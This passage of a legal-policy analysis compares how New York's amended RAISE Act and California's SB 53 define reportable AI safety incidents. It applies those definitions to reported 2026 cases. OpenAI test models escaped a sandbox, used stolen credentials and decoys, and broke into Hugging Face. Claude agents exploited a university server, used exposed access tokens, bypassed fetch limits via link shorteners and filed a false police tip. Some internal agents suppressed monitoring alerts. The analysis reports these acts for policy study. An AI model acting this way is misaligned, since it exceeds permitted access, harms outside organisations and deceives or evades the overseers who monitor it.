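New York also widened the last category, unauthorized use of a model. SB 1047 covered such use only if the user caused or materially enabled critical harm, whereas in New York any unauthorized use could qualify if it provided the evidence. But New York set a higher damage threshold for critical harm than SB 1047's $500 million. SB 1047's definition also covered "mass casualties," without giving a number, and other grave harms of similar severity.

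### What the amendment changed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (S8828) repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one. The new article changes "safety incident" to "critical safety incident" and uses California's four categories: theft of model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and deception. The deception category applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", the same wording as in SB 53.

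| Event | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Theft or escape of a model's weights | Reportable if it gives evidence of increased risk | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
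| Model acting without a user's request | Reportable if it gives evidence of increased risk | Reportable only if it fits another category, such as loss of control causing death or bodily injury |
| Critical failure of a control | Reportable if it gives evidence of increased risk | No category of its own |
| Unauthorized use of a model | Reportable if it gives evidence of increased risk | No category of its own |
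| Deception of the developer | No category of its own, but could count as unrequested behavior or a failed control | Reportable if it subverts controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Behavior in evaluations | No exclusion | Exclusion for deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it |

The 2026 amendment removed the duty to report most near misses. If thieves copy the weights of a model with advanced skills in biology, the developer does not have to report the theft as an incident until someone is hurt. If a model under test finds a flaw in its sandbox and reaches an outside company's server, the developer does not have to report that either, unless the model also deceived the developer or someone was harmed. Both events could have been safety incidents under the 2025 text.

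The harm conditions removed more test incidents from the reporting requirement than the exclusion did. If a model escapes during a test without deceiving its developer, the escape is not reportable, whatever the test's purpose, because nobody died or was injured. The exclusion matters when a model deceives its developer and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe during a test designed to bring out that behavior.

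The amendment widened the duty to report in a few ways. Developers must now report a loss of control that injures one person, even if it provides no evidence of larger risks. The amendment also roughly halved the number of casualties that makes an event catastrophic. Smaller frontier developers must now report too, though, as in California, only large ones face fines for failing to.

New York copied the exclusion, so its law is open to the same dispute over whether the clause exempts only tests of deception or any safety evaluation. The wording and the definition of "deploy" support the narrow reading in New York as they do in California. But SB 53 also calls for liberal construction to serve its purposes, and S8828 has no such clause, so the narrow reading has slightly less support in New York. A ruling by a California court would not bind New York's courts.

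The amendment also removed a record-keeping duty that could have helped to settle such disputes. The 2025 text required a developer to keep information on the tests it used in its safety assessments, in enough detail for others to replicate them, for as long as it deployed the model and five years afterward. Investigators could have used those records to work out what a test was designed to elicit. S8828 makes the purpose of a test legally important but has no equivalent duty. A developer must keep unredacted copies of the documents it redacts for publication, but these may contain little about how it built each test.

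In exchange, New York gained transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk, two of the other ways California learns of test findings. The 2025 text required neither, relying on incident reports, published safety protocols and the Attorney General's right to see those protocols in nearly full form.

### Why the governor and legislature agreed

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the changes the governor wants. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say that Hochul actively uses this practice. They quote her approval message, in which she objected that the RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

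The passages that Berman and Oberfield quote from the message do not single out the incident definition, but the complaint applies to it. A company reading the 2025 text could not easily tell how much evidence, or how large an increase in risk, would require it to report. California's harm conditions make three of its four categories easier to apply, but the deception category is hardly more specific than the text it replaced.

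Hochul also wanted New York's rules to match California's. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor presented the law as a "unified benchmark" for the two states while the federal government lagged. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Avoiding a patchwork is a reasonable concern for incident reports, since a company applying two definitions might have to do two legal analyses within three days of the same event. But that concern does not by itself explain why the common definition had to be the narrower one. Berman and Oberfield attribute the governor's position partly to aggressive lobbying by technology companies.

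The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had limited room to refuse Hochul's changes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an opening proposal nearly identical to SB 53, then an apparent stalemate, then a deal in which the legislators won back several provisions. They kept the 72-hour limit and the duty to report on a reasonable belief, and secured a new state office with wider powers than California's. They gave up the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they agreed to determine which companies the law covers by revenue rather than computing cost.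 Bores argued that the result showed SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

Neither City & State nor the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), mentions the incident definition among the gains or losses. The likeliest explanation for the evaluation exclusion is that it came with the rest of California's text and nobody negotiated over it separately. If so, New York adopted a rule about tests without publicly debating whether tests should be treated differently.

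### What still differs from California

A developer must report to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The clock starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Because the second trigger depends on which facts the developer knows, the developer can't postpone the deadline by putting off a formal decision.

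For deception, it can still be hard to determine when the reporting period starts. In the software repair example, an engineer who notices an incomplete log does not yet have grounds to believe the model deceived anyone. Once the engineer recovers the disguised command, the deception is clear, and the company already knew the test's purpose because it wrote the test. But the company may still argue that it cannot reasonably believe there is a materially increased catastrophic risk until its specialists have studied the model, which could take weeks. New York's shorter deadline makes less difference if the developer can dispute when the period began.

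New York also copied California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Neither state's rule covers a model that has escaped but has not yet hurt or deceived anyone.

Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has long experience with cybersecurity rules. The office may adopt regulations to implement the Act "as needed". In California, by contrast, changes to the definitions depend on recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

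This is probably the most important difference for behavior in tests. The New York office could issue a rule on what makes an evaluation "designed to elicit" deception, or require developers to write down a test's purpose before running it. It may also consider additional reporting requirements that would further safety and transparency, such as "post-critical safety incident information." The office might use this power to ask for reports of sandbox escapes that harmed nobody. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately left such events out and that an agency cannot add them. The office could fairly answer that, under the Act, the listed examples do not limit the kinds of information it may consider. A rule requiring reports of the deception tests that the statute exempts would be harder to defend.

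The office can share both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk with other government bodies, while California's sharing clause covers only incident reports. The office must also consider sending both to the Attorney General, and both are exempt from New York's public records law. Its yearly report, due from January 1, 2028, can recommend changes to the Act and include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could therefore discuss test findings that no developer had to report as incidents.

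**Penalties.** The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 text. California has a flat maximum of $1 million.

The Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, as did the 2025 text. This could exclude many tests of unreleased models. If a company trains and tests a model entirely in California, the model may have no connection with New York when it misbehaves, and giving it to an outside evaluator does not count as deploying it. The Act covers the model once the company releases it to New Yorkers, but does not specify whether the company must then report an incident from before the release.

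The 2025 text was to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after signing. Hochul signed S8828 eight days after that date. Going by the two texts, the original definition was therefore briefly in force, and S8828 has no transitional rule for those days. The amendment moved the start of the whole Act to January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53 took effect, so New York's amended definition did not apply when models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on outside systems during tests in 2026. S8828 also leaves open whether a developer must report an earlier incident that it first learns of in 2027.

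## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but New York's amended law had not yet taken effect. California says OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion. The harm conditions are a much bigger reason for this than the evaluation exclusion, which the news outlet KQED gave as part of the explanation.

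### From the test to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, identifies the test as a hacking challenge called ExploitGym (Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks.

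The models got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED notes that OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. On July 16 it published an account of the attack without knowing who was behind it. Many of the experts Bailey spoke with assumed a foreign government was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. The day before, it had disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face intrusion was "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. On August 26 OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure,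 according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Early reports described the attack as more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. But California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the attack's length at roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua, the complaint puts the number of AI agents involved at about 700. The known damage is small for an attack of this size. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and that no other datasets, models or applications used by its customers were affected.

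OpenAI's own monitoring apparently missed the attack. KQED reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. No court has ruled on these allegations.

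### The three categories that require harm

The agents got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Even if they had reached a model's weights there, SB 53's weight theft category would not apply, because nobody has reported an injury.

The intrusion is closer in kind to catastrophic harm, because OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the Act lists both as ways a catastrophe could happen. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". But access to five datasets falls far short of the Act's thresholds for casualties and damage.

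Loss of control is the category that best describes the event. For more than two days the models did things that OpenAI had not asked for and did not know about. The Act does not define the phrase, but any sensible definition would probably cover this. The category still does not apply, because it requires death or bodily injury. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, told KQED that this was the first very big case of a model escaping "in a way that actually harmed a third party", but the category does not cover the kind of harm that Hugging Face suffered.

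The July 2025 draft of California's law still included property damage in its loss-of-control category, so it would have made the intrusion reportable, or come close. Hugging Face could have argued that the intrusion into its datasets and the work of securing its systems were such damage, and OpenAI would have struggled to justify not reporting. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Removing property damage from the category may have decided whether California's first large loss-of-control case was reportable.

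### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

The deception category does not require harm, so it was the only realistic ground for a report. Apart from the exclusion, the main questions are whether the models deceived OpenAI itself and whether the event showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The models deceived Hugging Face, but lying to a third party does not count under the Act. Bailey cites Hugging Face's description of decoy activity intended to obscure what the system was doing. The models also used stolen credentials, which is a way of pretending to be somebody else.

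The evidence that the models deceived OpenAI is weaker. Bailey writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the models understood their restrictions and worked around them because the restrictions blocked their goal. That is good evidence that they subverted a control on purpose, but it isn't evidence of deception, since a model can get around a restriction without misleading anyone.

OpenAI's failure to notice the escape does not establish that the models deceived it either. OpenAI could have missed the escape because the models hid it or because nobody was watching closely enough. Bonta's complaint describes a flawed testing environment without proper oversight, which supports the second explanation. Poor monitoring would give less reason to suppose that the models had to deceive OpenAI to escape unnoticed.

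If the decoys also appeared in the records that OpenAI's monitors read, they might have misled both companies. But OpenAI could reply that the models had aimed the decoys at Hugging Face, and the words "to subvert" suggest that the aim matters. The best evidence would be the models' commands and written reasoning inside OpenAI's network. If a model had disguised a command there to keep OpenAI's monitoring from flagging it, that would meet this part of the definition.

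If investigators found such a command, the next dispute would be over catastrophic risk, the element that Arnold and Llerena expect to be hardest to satisfy. OpenAI could argue that it already knew the models were skilled at hacking, which was why it was testing them, and that it had removed filters that its released models have.

Other facts support the opposite conclusion. The Act lists hacking as one route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company without being asked to. In August, OpenAI wrote that its models were now "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across multiple systems if safeguards were insufficient (quoted in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). If an event only has to reveal a danger, not create one, OpenAI came close to conceding the point. This element is therefore arguable,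 and the lack of clear evidence that the models deceived OpenAI is probably the greater obstacle.

A later disclosure may fit the category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI described agents deployed inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The monitoring was OpenAI's own. If the agents interfered with it during ordinary work, the evaluation exclusion would not apply. It would still be undecided whether silencing an alert is a deceptive technique and whether the behavior showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

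### KQED's account of the exclusion

KQED reported that SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This omits the law's deception category and makes the exclusion sound much broader than it is.

The exclusion applies only to the deception category, so it could not have excused OpenAI from reporting an escape that injured someone. Even within that category, KQED's statement is correct only on the broad reading, which exempts any safety evaluation. The narrow reading does not exempt a test of hacking.

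OpenAI's lawyers could support the broad reading by pointing out that the company had told the models to attack, so some aggressive behavior was the purpose of the exercise. Breaking into a practice target takes some of the same skills as breaking out of a sandbox, but the testers wanted the models only to break into the target and had built the sandbox to keep them from getting out.

The Act's requirement of death or bodily injury in the loss-of-control category made more difference than its evaluation exclusion. Without the injury requirement, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion within 15 days of discovering it. If only the exclusion had been missing, OpenAI could still have argued that its models had not deceived it and that the event did not demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

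In the GitHub incident that OpenAI disclosed a day earlier, a model escaped and posted something publicly. The exclusion may be irrelevant there too, because KQED's account mentions no injury and no deception of the company.

Bailey writes that none of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York would have required a report of the event. This is true of New York's amended law, which uses California's categories. But the law's 2025 text would probably have required one, because the models left their sandbox without being asked and then attacked a real company.

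### The state's position and its critics

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports California's view that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The quoted parts of the emergency office's August testimony do not identify which requirement was missing. The office may have meant that the harm conditions were not met, and the quotes do not show that the state shares KQED's reading of the exclusion. They also do not show whether the office looked into the deception category, which would have required evidence from inside OpenAI.

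A duty to report would have added little to what the public learned about this intrusion. OpenAI disclosed it five days after Hugging Face did, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. SB 53's report form collects little beyond a short statement of what happened.

The duty would matter more for events that no victim makes public. Mission Local cites a Reuters report from early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking, and SB 53 did not require the company to report it. If California had known in May or June, it could have asked OpenAI about the security of its tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

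Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. He called it a meaningful bill that Governor Newsom was willing to sign, and said the work was not finished. By September he was more critical, and Pho reports that he thought Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law instead.

SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the intrusion. It covered autonomous behavior that no user had requested, even without an injury, but only if the behavior demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An attack on a real company is stronger evidence of increased risk than an escape attempt in a sealed environment. Wiener is probably right that the earlier bill would have applied, but OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion was over and had not made a critical harm more likely.

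Calvin was more troubled that OpenAI was carrying on. He contrasted the company with a California produce supplier that had withdrawn its lettuce during a federal investigation, which had linked the supplier to an outbreak of illness but had not confirmed it as the source. In his paraphrase, OpenAI was admitting that the same thing might happen again and that it did not know how to prevent it, which he called "pretty nuts". Better incident reporting would only partly address this objection, because the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company stop a test.

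Bailey complained mainly that he did not know when OpenAI first learned of the escape, whether Hugging Face had alerted it, how long the agents had been loose, or whether they had targeted anyone else. He called for standards on how companies identify and disclose incidents. Adding the intrusion to SB 53's list of reportable incidents would not have answered all his questions, because the report form requires so little information.

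Some of the people closest to SB 53 also want the state to receive more information. Scott Singer, who helped lead the expert report behind the law, is the lead writer of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study. It calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California ensure the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

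### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Bonta could investigate the intrusion without an incident report. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

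The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53, and neither Boone nor Xinhua mentions a claim under that Act. SB 53 could still become relevant, because California courts allow a plaintiff to use a breach of another statute as proof of an "unlawful" practice. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta instead alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of, while assuring the public that such tests took place under strict control.

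Neither of these laws has an exclusion for evaluations, so a test's purpose has a very different effect under them than under SB 53. A developer that removes a model's safeguards to see the worst it can do may have a better argument under SB 53 for not reporting the result, but Bonta cites the removal as part of what OpenAI did wrong. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew what the models could do.

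The remedies also differ. A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta is asking for court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it runs tests would probably matter more than the penalties in either case.

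Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this with 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. KQED had asked in July how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, and the figure partly answers that question for OpenAI. "Loss of control" has no agreed definition, so the incidents could range from an attack on another company to an agent briefly using a website it should not have.

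Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give details of all these incidents. He writes that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. If this is accurate, the state had to investigate to learn how many incidents there were, months after some of them happened, and still does not know what most of them involved. A reporting duty without a harm condition would have given the state at least a date and a short description of each incident.

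Some of Bonta's allegations come close to SB 53's definition of deception. In a passage Boone quotes, Bonta writes that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If Bonta can prove this, he may also have evidence that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident. He would first have to connect the deception to a particular event and show that the event met the category's other conditions. He doesn't have to show either under the Unfair Competition Law or the law of nuisance, which may be one reason he chose them.

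OpenAI also faces an accusation under a different part of SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation does not depend on whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a reportable incident.

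OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the intrusion the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI would continue to share information with the Attorney General. That statement conflicts with Bonta's account of how the company answered the subpoenas, and the court may have to decide which account is right. The published reports are evidence that OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face attack, but they do not explain why it had disclosed only 27 incidents.

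A coalition of state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI that its actions may have violated general consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Pusateri's point about other labs has some support. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed their own suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). It names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants alongside OpenAI, and several of its examples of models acting without human control involve Anthropic's Claude.

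## Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, about a month before the four nonprofits sued, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists things Claude had done on other organizations' websites. These events were much smaller than the Hugging Face intrusion. Some happened in tests, and at least one happened while a researcher was using Claude for ordinary work. On the published facts, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report any of them, mostly for reasons other than the evaluation exclusion.

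### What Anthropic found

Anthropic sorted the behavior into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Anthropic's report and the press coverage describe at least six cases, and the list may grow because the company refers to those it has identified "to date". In one, when Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, it ended up running commands on the university's server, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In another, Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens left exposed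 in a local government's property map.

Anthropic found the cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian retelling of TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted the review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the review's early stages. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of test runs. On July 30, it announced that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

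Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. By September 9, the review had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. Anthropic found the police tip 19 days later. A search for hacking is poorly suited to finding cases where a model uses a web form it should have left alone.

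### How serious the cases were

Anthropic judged that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. To its knowledge, none of the October cases involved customer data. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task.

The ranking is reasonable if it measures damage. But in the four break-ins, Anthropic had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack in what was supposed to be a simulation, and an evaluation partner had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. In September Anthropic cited those instructions as a reason to think such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The university case weakens that argument, because Claude exploited a flaw in a real server while trying to do a scientific analysis.

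Anthropic's response was stronger than one might expect from its severity rating. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. The company acknowledged that alignment training alone is not sufficient, at least in the short term.

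### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, the model submitted a tip about a real unsolved homicide on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site run by the Philadelphia Police Department. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

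The tip entered police records, but the email announcing it went to spam, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until September 28, when Anthropic found it in its test logs. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7. In a note at the end of its report, Anthropic gives the date as October 8, "as soon as our technical review was complete". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department then found the tip in the site's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

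The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They saw no sign that the model had breached their systems, but said this made it no less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. In a statement quoted by Fortune, they said technology companies must take "all appropriate steps" to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic said Claude seemed to be producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis might change this assessment.

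Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and then nine or ten more to tell the police. Neither California's nor New York's reporting limit penalizes a developer for being slow to notice an incident. If the tip had been a critical safety incident, California's 15-day limit would have run from the discovery to October 13, so a report to the state on the day Anthropic told the police would have been on time. The same report would probably have missed New York's 72-hour limit, had that law been in force.

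Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, helps explain the slowness. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

### Cases from tests that were not meant to elicit the behavior

The police tip does not fit any kind of critical safety incident. Nobody gained access to a model's weights, and nobody died or was injured. It is also doubtful that Anthropic lost control of the model. Much of the fault lay in the model's instructions, which were to invent a task on a random page and perform it, with no rule against submitting forms.

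The deception category seems a closer fit, because the tip was a false statement from a supposed witness. But the model deceived the police, not its developer, and did not subvert Anthropic's controls or monitoring. The tip also did not show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The incident therefore falls outside the category even if the exclusion is read narrowly and does not cover this exercise, which was not designed to elicit deception.

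The Act might not cover Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of smaller models. If the model falls below the computing threshold, California would encourage a report but not require one, however much harm the tip had done.

The tip was a weak example of a near miss. It didn't name or describe anyone, so it could hardly have led detectives to a suspect. If they had acted on it and someone had been injured, Anthropic might have had to argue about whether this was a loss of control.

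In a separate case, Claude models filed visa forms on a government website during tests (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*), when they should have stopped before the last step. This is better evidence of lost control than the police tip, but the loss-of-control category still requires death or bodily injury.

The Act treats the university server and property map incidents the same way whether Claude was being tested or doing ordinary work. Claude bypassed restrictions belonging to a university and a local government, but the deception category covers only the developer's own controls. Running commands on someone else's server resembles a cyberattack, which is one of the ways the Act says a catastrophe could occur, but the damage was far below the Act's thresholds.

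The link-shortening cases come closest to the deception category, although they sound the most trivial, because a shortened link hides its destination. If Anthropic had limited the fetching tool to keep Claude away from certain addresses, using a shortened link to reach one could count as a deceptive technique that subverts a developer's control. If the limit was only technical, such as a cap on address length, Claude was avoiding an inconvenience. Even if the limit was meant to block certain addresses, Anthropic could argue that reaching a blocked page does not show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The exclusion would matter only if that argument failed.

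The more serious break-ins also do not meet the reporting thresholds. Nobody has reported an injury, and Anthropic says that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in any of the four. If that is right, the deception category is hard to apply. There is some evidence about the danger, however. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm. Anthropic released the transcript for others to examine.

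The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience when it tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Because the testers had provided the access, the model did not escape from anything, but this makes no difference under SB 53, whose loss-of-control category depends on whether someone was hurt. If the model had misled its testers, it would also matter whether the deception category covers outside evaluators, which is unsettled.

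### Internal use

The clearest case outside a test occurred during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database "without paying the fee", according to the report as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The project was not an evaluation of the model, so the exclusion cannot apply on either reading.

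The event still does not qualify, and deleting the exclusion from SB 53 would not change that. An unpaid fee is not an injury, the restriction was the agency's rather than the developer's, and it is hard to see how the episode shows a higher risk of catastrophe. The draft of July 8, 2025 also covered a loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage, so the state could at least have argued that the unpaid fee counted.

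Anthropic would have had to mention the case to California only if it considered the case relevant to its quarterly summary of internal-use risk. Such a summary probably would not include a single unpaid database query, but it might include a pattern of agents ignoring restrictions.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether there is such a pattern. In August, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model deployed internally had acted outside its authorized container. In a follow-up letter on September 2, he complained that the company's answer had not addressed the question (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic had written on August 31 that it was extending its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Any count for earlier months would therefore depend partly on how much the company had been checking.

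### Whom Anthropic told

Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved federal, state and local government websites. It also notified each agency because Claude had used the agency's website, not because the agency regulates Anthropic.

Anthropic cited openness rather than a legal duty as its reason for publishing the report. It described the report as part of an effort to report on model behavior more often, alongside its system cards and risk reports. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, called the disclosure voluntary. He found it encouraging but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny.

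The federal government may now expect more, but reports differ on what. Stan reports that the White House requires disclosure, whereas IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a directive for AI companies to secure their systems. A duty to disclose could cover cases that California's definitions leave out, but a duty to secure systems would not by itself require companies to inform the public.

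The company withheld the names of the organizations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But the Philadelphia police spoke up, so the public knows much more about the police tip than about cases that were technically more serious.

### Disclosures by Google and Meta

Meta and Google had similar incidents. On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in a test in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. The security company Irregular was running both Meta's and Google's tests.

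Neither account mentions an injury or a model deceiving its developer, so SB 53 probably did not require a report from either company. With disclosure left to the developer, Google's case became public about four months after the test, and only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

Voluntary reports also let the developer choose which examples the public sees. METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report drew on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weak monitoring limits what a reporting law can achieve, since a developer can report only the incidents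 it discovers.

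## The EU Code of Practice, serious incidents and the research exemption

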